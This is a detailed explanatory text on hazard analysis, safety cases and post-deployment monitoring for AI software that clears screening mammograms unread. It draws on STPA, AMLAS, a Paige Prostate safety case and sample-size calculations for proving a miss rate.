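The ranking depends on how accurate the team's guesses are. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example in which a model that is not robust scores 240, with the maximum score of 10 for difficulty of noticing. A network failure that interrupts the data scores only 16, because it gets the lowest score for difficulty of noticing. Yet after the timeout in Aberdeen, readers could not tell which women had no result.

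A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks at what flows between the steps. Analysts apply a fixed list of guide words to each flow and ask how it could deviate from the plan. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, use a version for computer systems called SHARD. Its guide words are omission, commission (something happens when it should not), early, late and value. Applying "value" to a screening result gives this line:

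| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the software to the woman's record | Value | A high-scoring exam has a low score in the record | The system swaps two women's results | A woman with cancer gets a normal result |

A bow-tie diagram puts one dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then mark the barriers on each path. One path, with its barriers in italics, could be:

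Scanner update changes the images → *threshold check* → woman with cancer gets a normal result → *advice to see a GP about any change* → late diagnosis

The right-hand side of the diagram has few barriers if the service clears cases without anyone reading them. The left-hand side can make a service look safer than it is if two barriers depend on the same thing, such as one member of staff hearing about the update.

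### Why it is hard to put a probability on the risk

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They can split the probability into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm.

In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 of the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. The Stockholm data on women who skipped a screen suggest that delayed detection lowered 20-year survival by about 15 percentage points among those whose cancers could have been found earlier. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of one extra breast cancer death for every 39,000 women cleared without a radiologist reading their mammograms. Because the harm is death, severity is at its maximum, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on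 its probability.

That probability is much less certain for a learned model than for a mechanical part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, argue that software does not fail at random as hardware does. A valve wears out at some average rate, but a fixed model normally gives the same images the same score every time. A programme can still measure how often its model misses cancers, but that rate may not hold after a change such as the scanner update in Aberdeen.

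Rare errors also take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that the software wrongly clears fewer than 1 in 5,000 women, a programme would have to follow about 15,000 cleared women and find no missed cancers. This could take up to three years in England, and the manufacturer might have updated the model by then, as Vara did three times during PRAIM.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, a manufacturer following ISO 14971 lists the possible consequences and uses those to judge the risk. That is safer than inventing a number, but the manufacturer must first have thought of the dangerous situation. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) also criticises the standard for concentrating on risks that lead directly to patient harm and not fully capturing those that arise when clinicians misunderstand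 an AI system or trust it too much.

### Harm without a failure

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is based on the idea that a system can do harm even when none of its parts has failed. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as it landed. Engineers knew that sensors in the legs could give a false landing signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The sensors gave a false signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

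An FMEA might have missed this, because the sensors and the software both behaved as expected. STPA instead treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask who or what can issue each instruction, what information they have, and when the instruction would be dangerous. There are four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back.
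3. Find the circumstances in which each instruction would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, and write requirements to prevent them.

The rest of this example applies the steps to a hypothetical breast-screening programme. It screens 100,000 women a year, and each woman is screened every three years. Software scores every mammogram from 0 to 100. A routing rule clears exams that score below 20, about 55% of the total, without anyone reading them. Two radiologists read each of the others. Every woman should have her result within two weeks.

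### Losses and hazards

The programme wants to prevent late diagnosis, needless tests and a loss of trust that leads women to stop attending. Four hazards could cause these losses:

| Hazard | What it means | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clearance | A woman gets a normal result although her images or symptoms call for a clinician's review | Late diagnosis, loss of trust |
| Wrong record | A woman's record contains the result of someone else's mammogram | Late diagnosis, needless tests, loss of trust |
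| Overdue result | A woman has no result two weeks after her mammogram | Late diagnosis, loss of trust |
| Overloaded clinics | The programme refers more women than the clinics can see promptly | Late diagnosis, loss of trust |

Leveson and Thomas's rules require a hazard to be a state of the whole system that its designers or operators can do something about. "The software fails" would not qualify, because it is only one possible cause of a wrong clearance. Analysts who started there might never look at the letters or the radiographers' notes. A tumour that no scan or symptom could reveal would not qualify either, because it is outside the programme's control.

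A hazard does not always cause harm. Most women who report a lump do not have cancer, so sending one of them a normal result without a review will usually do no harm. It is still a hazard because she might have cancer.

### Who controls what

The next step is to list the parts of the programme, what each one does and what information it has:

| Part | What it does | Information it has |
|---|---|---|
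| Manufacturer | Releases new versions of the model and recommends a threshold | Complaints and accuracy reports |
| Programme managers | Set the threshold and switch unread clearing on or off | Monthly rates of clearing and referral, and interval cancers up to three years later |
| Radiologists | Refer or clear the women whose exams they read | Images, radiographers' notes and the results of further tests |
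| Routing rule | Clears an exam or sends it to the radiologists | The model's score |
| Model | Scores each exam | The images |
| Scanner, operated by a radiographer | Produces the images | The radiographer's settings |
| Screening office | Sends letters and books appointments | Decisions by the routing rule and the radiologists |

In a full analysis, this would be a diagram, with instructions running down and information running back up. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the information it needs to act safely.

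This programme has several such flaws. The routing rule can close a case but uses only a score, while the radiographer's notes go to radiologists, who never open the cases the rule closes. The managers can stop the system from clearing cases that no radiologist has read, but nobody tells them when an engineer updates a scanner. They may also not learn of the rule's mistakes for three years.

### Four ways for one instruction to be unsafe

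Leveson and Thomas examine each instruction in four ways. It may be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to let it last too long or stop too soon. For the instruction "clear this exam", the results include:

| Type of problem | Unsafe circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The rule does not clear low-risk exams when radiologists already have a two-week backlog | Overdue result |
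| Given wrongly | The rule clears an exam that shows a visible tumour | Wrong clearance |
| Given wrongly | The rule clears the exam of a woman who has reported a lump | Wrong clearance |
| Given wrongly | The rule clears an exam because of another woman's score | Wrong record |
| Too early | The rule clears an exam before the last image arrives | Wrong clearance |
| Too late | The rule clears an exam after the two-week deadline | Overdue result |
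| Applied too long | Unread clearing continues on a scanner after an update has changed its images | Wrong clearance |
| Stopped too soon | Managers switch off unread clearing before they have found people to read the extra exams | Overdue result |

Clearing one exam takes an instant, so it cannot last too long or stop too soon. The last two rows therefore cover the managers' permission for the rule to clear exams, which stays in force until they withdraw it.

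Returning to human reading can also delay results (final row), which is easy to overlook because it seems the safe choice whenever something looks wrong. This programme would suddenly need another 110,000 human readings a year. If it has let its readers go, switching off the software will delay results for everyone, including women with cancer.

The table describes the actual circumstances, not what the software or staff believe. An entry such as "The rule clears an exam because the score is wrong" would mix the dangerous action with one of its causes and draw attention away from the other causes.

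### Three loss scenarios

Analysts now work backwards from each unsafe action to explain how it could happen. Leveson and Thomas suggest looking for a broken controller, a flawed decision rule, an unsafe instruction from elsewhere, or a mistaken picture of the situation. They also suggest looking for correct instructions that something further along the chain carried out badly. Three scenarios show different ways a wrong clearance can arise.

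In the first scenario, a radiographer notices that one image is blurred and retakes it. The network is slow, so the software receives the four original images first. The blur hides a small tumour, the exam scores 12, and the rule clears it. The sharp image arrives ten minutes later, but the system does not reopen the case.

The second scenario begins when an engineer updates a scanner that takes mammograms of 1,000 women a month. The new images get slightly lower scores, and the rule clears 650 exams a month instead of 550. If 1 in 200 of the 100 extra cleared exams shows a cancer, the programme misses one more cancer every two months. The managers see the share of exams cleared across the whole programme rise from 55% to about 56% and take this as normal variation.

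In the third scenario, every component works as designed. A woman tells the radiographer about a lump, and the radiographer types a note, as the programme's instructions require. Dense tissue hides the tumour on the X-ray. The model finds nothing suspicious in the images and gives a score of 8. The rule clears the exam because 8 is below 20, and the office promptly sends a normal result. The radiologists read the notes on every exam they receive, but they do not receive this one. The woman trusts the result and waits six months before seeing her GP.

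Each scenario leads to a requirement that the programme can test:

| Scenario | Safety requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Late image | The system must not clear an exam until the software has scored the final set of images | Send a replacement image after scoring in 100 test exams. The system must withdraw all 100 clearances and score the exams again before any letter goes out |
| Scanner update | The system must send a scanner's exams to radiologists if its software has changed since the last threshold check | Change the software version on a test scanner. Every exam from it must reach the radiologists |
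| Reported lump | The system must not clear an exam unread if the woman has reported a symptom | Record a symptom in 100 low-scoring test exams, using every method that radiographers use. All 100 must reach the radiologists |

"The software must be accurate" would be a poor requirement, because nobody could say exactly when the programme had met it. For fixed rules like these, the variety of the tests matters more than their number, since a hundred tests with typed notes would not reveal that the system ignores notes on paper forms.

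The requirements also add work for radiologists. If 3% of women report a symptom and their scores are typical, radiologists will have to read 1,650 exams that the rule would otherwise have cleared. That reduces the 110,000 readings saved each year by 3,300, which seems a small loss for closing an obvious gap.

### What STPA finds that other methods may miss

The case of the reported lump is the best reason to use STPA. Retraining the model would not help, because the evidence of cancer is in the note. An FMEA might also miss the problem. In the old process, the radiologist read the note, and that step could fail. Cleared exams no longer include that step, so a team going through the new process step by step would not list it.

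Staff at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm found a similar gap without STPA when they prepared to replace one of two radiologists with AI. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* that radiologists and radiographers worried that a single reader might overlook notes about symptoms. The hospital planned to have radiographers flag these cases, which would send them to a special list. The researchers found this risk through discussions that mostly lasted about half an hour, without drawing a control structure.

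Leveson and Thomas claim much more for STPA. They write that in every comparison, it found all the causes that older methods found and many others, and took less time and money. But they developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the evidence.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives a more concrete example from Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google says that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests the method can be worth the effort, although it is easier to say what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

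### What it depends on

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action "provably complete". That claim is plausible for the types, but not for the circumstances that analysts write in the table. A team that did not know radiographers sometimes retake images would miss the late-image scenario.

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, says that results depend on the experts in the team much more in STPA than in a conventional safety analysis. Their own team applied STPA to software that American states use to score patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The team included machine-learning researchers, an STPA specialist and a sociologist, whose contribution they found valuable. A team analysing breast screening would similarly need radiographers and office staff, and preferably women who have attended screening.

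The final step, writing scenarios, relies most on the analysts' imagination. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with the orderly search for unsafe actions. Thomas has since tested a more formal procedure, which is more repeatable and often reveals previously unknown flaws, but has more rules and takes longer to teach.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts consider the worst case so that they do not dismiss a danger because they expect some safeguard to work. This can produce a long list of scenarios with no indication of which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they could cause, but this does not separate the three above, which all end in a late diagnosis.

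A programme therefore also needs data. It can estimate the harm from a scanner update by running its software on images from different machines, as Schurz and colleagues did in Sweden. It can count how often radiographers retake images and how many women report symptoms. STPA can identify the danger that the rule will clear a visible tumour, but the programme needs ordinary accuracy studies to estimate how many such tumours the model will miss.

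### Adaptations for machine learning

Training data may cause a learned model to make a dangerous decision, whereas engineers can often trace a dangerous decision in conventional software to a rule somebody wrote. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two analysed how developers built the system as well as how it operated, and only one was about health care.

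Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds two things to the control structure. The first is the model's development, from data preparation to deployment. For mammography software, this would prompt analysts to ask who decides which scanners the training images come from, and whether that person learns which scanners the customers use. The Swiss results on Philips machines suggest these questions are worth asking.

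DeepSTPA's second addition is to model the layers inside the neural network. This seems less useful to a screening programme, which can change a threshold or exclude a scanner but cannot repair a layer. Qi and colleagues demonstrated DeepSTPA on an automatic braking system for cars. They compared it with an earlier analysis mainly by how much more of the system it modelled. This comparison does not show that the extra detail would prevent accidents.

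In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found that STPA needs only a few changes for AI. They tried it on three systems, including one being developed in the Netherlands to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) in premature babies. They then wrote a guide called PHASE for people with no training in safety engineering, and four people tested an early draft. A simpler guide could help hospitals that have no safety engineers, but a good analysis also needs knowledge of the clinic, which a guide cannot supply.

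### Hazard analyses in health care

Radiotherapy teams have more experience with these methods than screening teams do. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes six studies that used STPA and 11 that used fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back through combinations of causes. Nine of those 11 also used FMEA, so many teams apparently do not expect one method to find every hazard.

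Some teams also compare the failures they predicted with those that occurred. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA at a British hospital that gives radical radiotherapy to about 350 lung cancer patients a year. Seven staff listed 36 possible failures, and the researchers compared these with two years of incident reports. A screening programme could do the same with its own incident reports, though these will not include a wrong clearance that nobody has discovered.

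*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applies STPA to radiotherapy that adapts during treatment. The hazards it identifies include treating the wrong patient, giving the wrong dose, and adapting the treatment without improving the patient's outcome or quality of life. Screening programmes could similarly treat it as a hazard if software finds more cancers without preventing advanced disease, even if every cancer it finds is real.

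Jatho and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a system's purpose and what it measures. American states introduced prescription monitoring to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the developers designed the risk score to reduce the illegal supply and misuse of prescription drugs. Prescribing and misuse fell while overdose deaths rose. Jatho and colleagues conclude that the system could be having the opposite of its intended effect. These trends do not prove it, since many other things affect overdose deaths, but testing the score's accuracy would not have revealed the possibility.

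Stefanakos and colleagues analysed MammoBot, an experimental robot that supports women who cannot hold the position needed for a mammogram. They used SHARD to find technical and procedural problems, and STPA to examine how the patient and the radiographer interact with the robot. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The team used these findings to change the robot's requirements while it was still a prototype, when changes are easiest to make.

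Hagiwara and colleagues come closest to analysing a referral decision. They applied STPA to AI that helps clinicians make a diagnosis, and found 12 unsafe actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the clinician misunderstands the AI's explanation because it is technically correct but does not match how the clinician thinks about the case. They designed a display that warns clinicians when different methods of explaining the AI's answer disagree, but have not yet tested its usability with clinicians.

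Their analysis covers little of the danger of clearing cases that no clinician has read, because they assume that a clinician checks every diagnosis, and they leave out poor data and algorithm errors. They also list "Clinician relies too heavily on CADx system" (CADx means computer-aided diagnosis) as a hazard, although it is a cause under Leveson and Thomas's rules. A team that copied this list for an autonomous system would start with dangers that cannot arise when no clinician sees the case.

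The inventory from S:t Göran has the same limitation. The researchers reduced an initial 87 risks to 23, and the staff agreed on 51 ways to deal with them. They expected a shutdown of the AI to disrupt the work and delay diagnoses. That is reasonable when a radiologist reads every mammogram, but in a programme that clears cases without a radiologist reading them, a shutdown could also lead to normal results for women whose images nobody has examined. A hospital that switches between these arrangements therefore needs a new hazard analysis, even if it keeps the same software.

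## The argument that a system is safe enough to use

A hazard analysis lists the dangers in a screening programme and sets a requirement for controlling each one. Someone must still decide whether meeting those requirements makes it acceptable for the system to clear mammograms without a person reading them. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision and the evidence behind them, so that people who did not build the system can check both.

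Safety cases are compulsory in Britain's nuclear, railway and defence industries, and clinical safety standards for the NHS in England require them too. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these NHS standards, which defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A hospital therefore cannot simply reuse another hospital's case, even for the same software.

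### From one claim down to the evidence

A safety case starts with one broad claim. Engineers split it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keep splitting until they reach claims that a test or study can settle. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The notation uses separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the setting in which a claim holds. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

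For the hypothetical programme in the hazard analysis, the top claim could be: "Clearing exams that score below 20 unread is safe enough for women without symptoms in this programme." It might rest on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 of every 1,000 cleared exams show a cancer | Follow-up of cleared women until after their next screen | The programme learns of every cancer diagnosed elsewhere | The manufacturer may have replaced the model by then |
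| The rule sends every excluded exam to a radiologist | Test exams with late images, reported symptoms and updated scanners | Radiographers record every symptom women mention | Staff may record symptoms in a way nobody tested |
| Each result reaches the right woman's record | A check of 10,000 results against the original images | The name on the original images is correct | The check may not include a network failure |
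| Radiologists can take over again without long delays | A week's rehearsal at one site | The programme keeps enough trained readers | One site may cope when the whole programme would not |

All four claims have to hold. If results sometimes end up in the wrong record, better evidence of the model's accuracy will not help. Writing down the doubts is useful because the managers can act on each one. For example, they might respond to the first by asking the manufacturer to keep one version of the model in use for longer.

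A safety case should also name the people responsible for each control. If a patient comes to harm, a court may use it to work out what went wrong, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's my role?*

### Paige Prostate in an NHS hospital

Paige Prostate, made by the company Paige, helps pathologists look for cancer in prostate biopsies, but the pathologists make every diagnosis. Jia and colleagues, two of whom have worked for Paige, developed a safety case for its use at one of three NHS sites that were trying it.

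They first mapped the workflow. Laboratory staff prepare slides from the biopsy and scan them, and the software labels each slide suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the most suspicious point and produces a map of the tissue that may be cancerous. A second module grades the cancer by how aggressive it looks. The pathologist examines the slides, can click a button to see the software's results, and writes the diagnosis.

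To keep patients' identities from Paige's software, the hospital's systems removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. This created a new way for results to reach the wrong patient, so the hospital's IT specialists gave each patient's results a unique link in the laboratory's records. The other two sites connected the software differently, so their risks may differ.

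The team found eight hazards and compared them with the list from the software's development:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Compared with the development list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software labels a cancerous slide benign | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same risk |
| Software labels a benign slide suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same risk |
| Marked point is in benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor | Lower risk, because of the map |
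| Map leaves out some of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific |
| Map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More specific |
| Map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific |
| Grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More specific |
| Result is late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Same risk |

Jia and colleagues say they identified new hazards that could not have been found during development. This is slightly overstated, because the four "more specific" hazards are detailed versions of one already on the list. But these hazards do reflect real changes. The version approved in the United States had no tissue map, and the grading hazard comes from using the two modules together. The removal of patients' identities is the clearest example of a hazard that approval had not covered, because the hospital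 added that step itself.

Some of the hazards occurred during the trial. In one case the software marked benign tissue while the tumour, 0.6 mm long, was elsewhere on the slide. In an earlier study, before the map existed, a similar error led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign.

The top claim of the safety case is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of using the software. Four claims support it, covering missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong results and late results. Five more claims link the causes of these hazards to controls, such as testing the model, training pathologists and using an extra stain that helps to identify cancer. All five are still marked with the diamond as undeveloped, because the evaluation and hospital safety teams had not yet supplied the evidence. The team also had too little data to calculate how often each hazard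 occurs. The published case is therefore a well-organised plan for showing that the software is safe, which the hospital still has to carry out.

### The same argument without a pathologist

Suppose that a hospital let this software report a biopsy as benign whenever it found nothing suspicious on any slide, and pathologists read only the other biopsies. Some of the claims would fail:

| Claim | What happens to it |
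|---|---|
| The hospital controls missed cancers | Fails. Training and instructions for pathologists no longer help, and nobody orders the extra stain. Only the testing of the model remains |
| Results reach the right patient | Becomes weaker. The link still works, but nobody sees the result and the slides together |
| Late results do little harm | Fails. The patient has to wait, or gets a false all-clear if the system treats a missing result as benign |
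| The hospital controls false alarms and wrong maps or grades | Holds, because these errors occur only on suspicious slides, which a pathologist still reads |

One remaining safeguard is that a biopsy produces several slides, so the software can miss cancer on one and still flag another. This does not help a patient whose cancer is visible on only one slide.

The risk ratings would also need replacing. The team rated late results as negligible because pathologists can work without the software, so that rating would no longer apply. It rated missed cancers as low in likelihood, which its scale defines as "unlikely to happen, rare, remote", without a number. Changing that rating to medium would raise the risk from moderate to major, and the team's rules do not allow a hospital to accept a major risk without further controls. A vague rating may be good enough while a pathologist reads every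 slide, but without a pathologist, safety would depend on how often the software actually misses cancers.

### AMLAS

A method from the University of York, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), helps developers produce the missing evidence about the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case. For the breast-screening programme, they might look like this:

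| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define what the model must do for the system to be safe | It must not give low scores to visible cancers |
| 2. Turn this into requirements that developers can measure | At most 2% of the cancers that readers find score below 20, on every type of scanner |
| 3. Show that the data are suitable | Images come from every type of scanner, with three years of follow-up |
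| 4. Justify how developers trained and chose the model | A log explains why they chose this version over the others |
| 5. Test the model on data its developers have not used | A separate team runs it on new cases |
| 6. Show that it still works in the real system | The team repeats the tests on the hospital's own equipment and plans how to monitor it |

The first two stages are often difficult. In an example about a self-driving car, Paterson and colleagues first turn "obey stop signs" into three requirements, including detecting a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. In the second stage, they turn these into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of how accurately a model finds objects in images. Deciding what counts as dangerous is harder in medicine. When researchers applied AMLAS to software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, clinicians, developers and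 safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe.

Results from the fifth stage can also mislead, because AMLAS recommends testing on a larger share of difficult cases than the system will receive in use. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not show how often the model would miss a cancer among women in ordinary screening, so a programme needs a second test to measure that.

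*Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) consulted two manufacturers, one of which makes AI that reads mammograms. The manufacturers tended to treat accuracy figures as proof of safety, and their subgroup checks and post-deployment monitoring had gaps. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns against this use of accuracy figures because a good average can hide failures on rare forms of a disease.

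AMLAS can help show that a model meets its requirements, but not that those requirements are strict enough. Paterson and colleagues say that defining precise safety requirements is still an open problem. A programme that allows the software to miss 2% of cancers has to justify that figure by comparing it with something else.

### Safe compared with what?

Software can be safer than one radiologist but less safe than two. In Denmark, a single reader had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and two readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Of every 1,000 cancers, software with a sensitivity of 68% would find 43 more than the single reader but 59 fewer than the pair.

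The result also depends on what information the human readers have. Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, examined the case for software that recommends referrals from eye scans at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The software matched the best two of eight experts and beat the other six when the experts saw only the scans, but it matched the best five and beat the other three when they also had clinical notes and another type of image. The second comparison is fairer because clinicians normally have this information.

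A third possible comparison is with the service as it really runs, including its delays. Suppose that 100,000 women are due for screening and 1,200 of them have cancers that will appear before the next screen. Two readers would find 75% of these, but the programme can read only 80,000 women's mammograms on time:

| Arrangement | Women screened on time | Cancers found on time |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with enough staff | 100,000 | 900 |
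| Two readers, with the present staff | 80,000 | 720 |
| Software clears 55% unread and misses 2% of the cancers readers would find | 100,000 | 882 |

A programme should compare unread clearing with the best arrangement its staff could manage. Unread clearing looks much safer than the present service, but the present service is failing. The same staff can do 160,000 readings a year, which is enough for one person to read every mammogram, with software as the second reader and 60,000 readings left for arbitration. NICE has asked for a similar comparison for the skin-cancer software DERM.

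Where there is no screening, software might find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed. It could still do more harm than good, because screening also leads to needless referrals and overdiagnosis, and finding a cancer early is of little use if the patient cannot get treatment.

### Non-inferiority margins

Once researchers have chosen a comparison, they often run a non-inferiority test, as in the Spanish trial and MASAI. The new system passes if even the worst result in the confidence interval is within the margin they set in advance, so it can pass even if it is worse than the old one by less than that margin.

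*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a British study of mammography software, used a margin of five percentage points. A fall in specificity from 92% to 87% would be at the edge of this margin. Kelly and colleagues also used a 5% margin, so Google's software passed the test for specificity although it would have referred about one more woman in 100 than the first reader.

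Applied to the English screening figures from earlier, a five-point loss would have these effects:

| | Now | After a five-point loss | Change per 1,000 women screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 70% | 0.6 fewer cancers found |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 91.9% | 49 more needless referrals |

Software that lowered sensitivity by four percentage points could pass a large enough trial. If it were then used across England, screening would find about 1,000 fewer cancers a year.

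The size of a margin can be hard to judge from the percentage alone. The Spanish trial's 5% margin for referrals was relative, so it allowed only about 2.4 extra referrals per 1,000 women. A margin of five percentage points of specificity would have allowed roughly 20 times as many. MASAI's 20% margin for interval cancers was also relative, and it allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A margin of five percentage points of sensitivity would have allowed about 34.

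Based on the figures in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), the MASAI trial's confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

Small losses can add up over repeated tests. If each new version of the software only has to come within five percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, three updates could lower sensitivity by almost 15 points without any of them failing.

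An overall margin can also hide the cancers missed when software clears cases that no one reads. In Spain, the total number of cancers found rose even though the software had cleared 11 cases with cancer. A safety case for clearing cases unread therefore needs a separate limit on missed cancers among the cleared cases.

### How many cleared cases a claim needs

Suppose that a programme follows n cleared women and finds no missed cancers. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

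e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

To show that the software misses at most 0.5 cancers per 1,000 cleared women, the programme therefore needs 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000 women and no misses. A single missed cancer raises the number considerably:

| Missed cancers | Cleared women needed for a limit of 0.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |

A programme should plan for some misses. Readers found cancers in PRAIM's tagged cases at a rate of 1 in 5,800. Software with that true miss rate would have only about a one in three chance of missing no cancers among 6,000 women. If the programme followed 21,000 women and allowed up to five misses, the same software would pass more than 80% of the time.

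By the same method, the upper limit is about 0.22 per 1,000 for Vara's software in PRAIM and about 0.91 per 1,000 for Transpara in the Spanish trial, so only Vara's software would meet the 0.5 limit. Both figures include only cancers that readers found, so neither shows what full follow-up would find.

With full follow-up, the safety case must include a definition of a missed cancer. If every interval cancer in England counted as a miss, the present service would have about 3 misses per 1,000 cleared women, six times the limit of 0.5. Counting only the 20% or so that left some sign on the earlier mammogram gives about 0.6 per 1,000, and counting only those that most readers would have caught gives about 0.2. The reviewers should not know whether a person or the software cleared each case. They also need to check cancers found at the next screen, since some may have been visible at the previous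 one.

The women have to be fully followed because those who disappear from the records may have cancer too. If 600 of the 6,000 moved away, the other 5,400 would support a limit of only 0.56 per 1,000, and even that assumes the women who moved were no more likely than the rest to have a missed cancer.

The same rule applies to the share of cancers missed. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that found software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. The study included 547 women with cancer. Even if radiologists had detected all 547, the upper limit on the share missed would be 3/547, or about 0.55%. In England, missing that share would mean missing more than 100 cancers a year.

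### Why subgroups need far more data

Because small groups hardly affect an overall result, the programme has to meet the limit separately with women from each group. If it screens 100,000 women a year and clears 55% of every group, collecting 6,000 cleared women from one group takes this long:

| Group's share of all women | Cleared women needed overall | Years of screening |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,000 | 0.2 |
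| 10% | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 300,000 | 5.5 |
| 0.5% | 1,200,000 | 22 |

Each figure assumes no missed cancers, and follow-up adds another three years. Checking many groups increases the numbers again. To be 95% sure that the limit holds in every one of ten groups, the programme would need about 10,600 cleared women from each.

Large studies can provide some of this evidence. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 past mammograms from seven sites, an average of about 39,000 per site, and found at least non-inferior results for each site and each of four makes of scanner. But the study simulated software as one of two readers, so a person would still have read every case.

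Testing the software on past cancers is quicker than waiting for new ones. To show that it clears at most 2% of a group's cancers, developers need to test it on 150 cancers from that group (3 ÷ 0.02) and find that it clears none. If a group makes up 2% of women and has an average cancer rate, English screening finds about 390 cancers in it each year, so about five months of national records could supply enough. These records would include only cancers that human readers had found, which may also be easier for software to find. Until a programme has evidence for a group, it can keep sending that group's scans to human readers, as NICE has asked hospitals to do for patients with black or brown skin.

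## Monitoring in use and the return to human reading

A safety case describes a system as it was tested. Scanners, software and patients change afterwards, so a programme that clears mammograms without a human reading them has to keep checking that its evidence still applies. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

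The quickest measurements reveal the least about missed cancers:

| When | What a programme can measure | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Rejected images, missing results, the spread of scores, the share of exams cleared | A broken connection, or a scanner whose images now score differently | Whether any cleared woman has cancer |
| Within days | The referral rate, once radiologists have read the other exams | A threshold that is far too low or too high | Whether the right women were referred |
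| Within weeks | Biopsy results | A large fall in the number of cancers found | Cancers among cleared women |
| Within about three years | Interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen | Cancers the software wrongly cleared | Anything in time to help those women |

In Kelly and colleagues' London test of Google's software, the AI typically returned its result 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took two days. A screening programme can therefore spot some faults before it sends any letters.

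### What is known about ATMON

Vara's monitoring system is ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to Vara, it sets an operating point for each screening site and then tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these measurements move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara offers ATMON to all its customers, including those whose radiologists still read every case.

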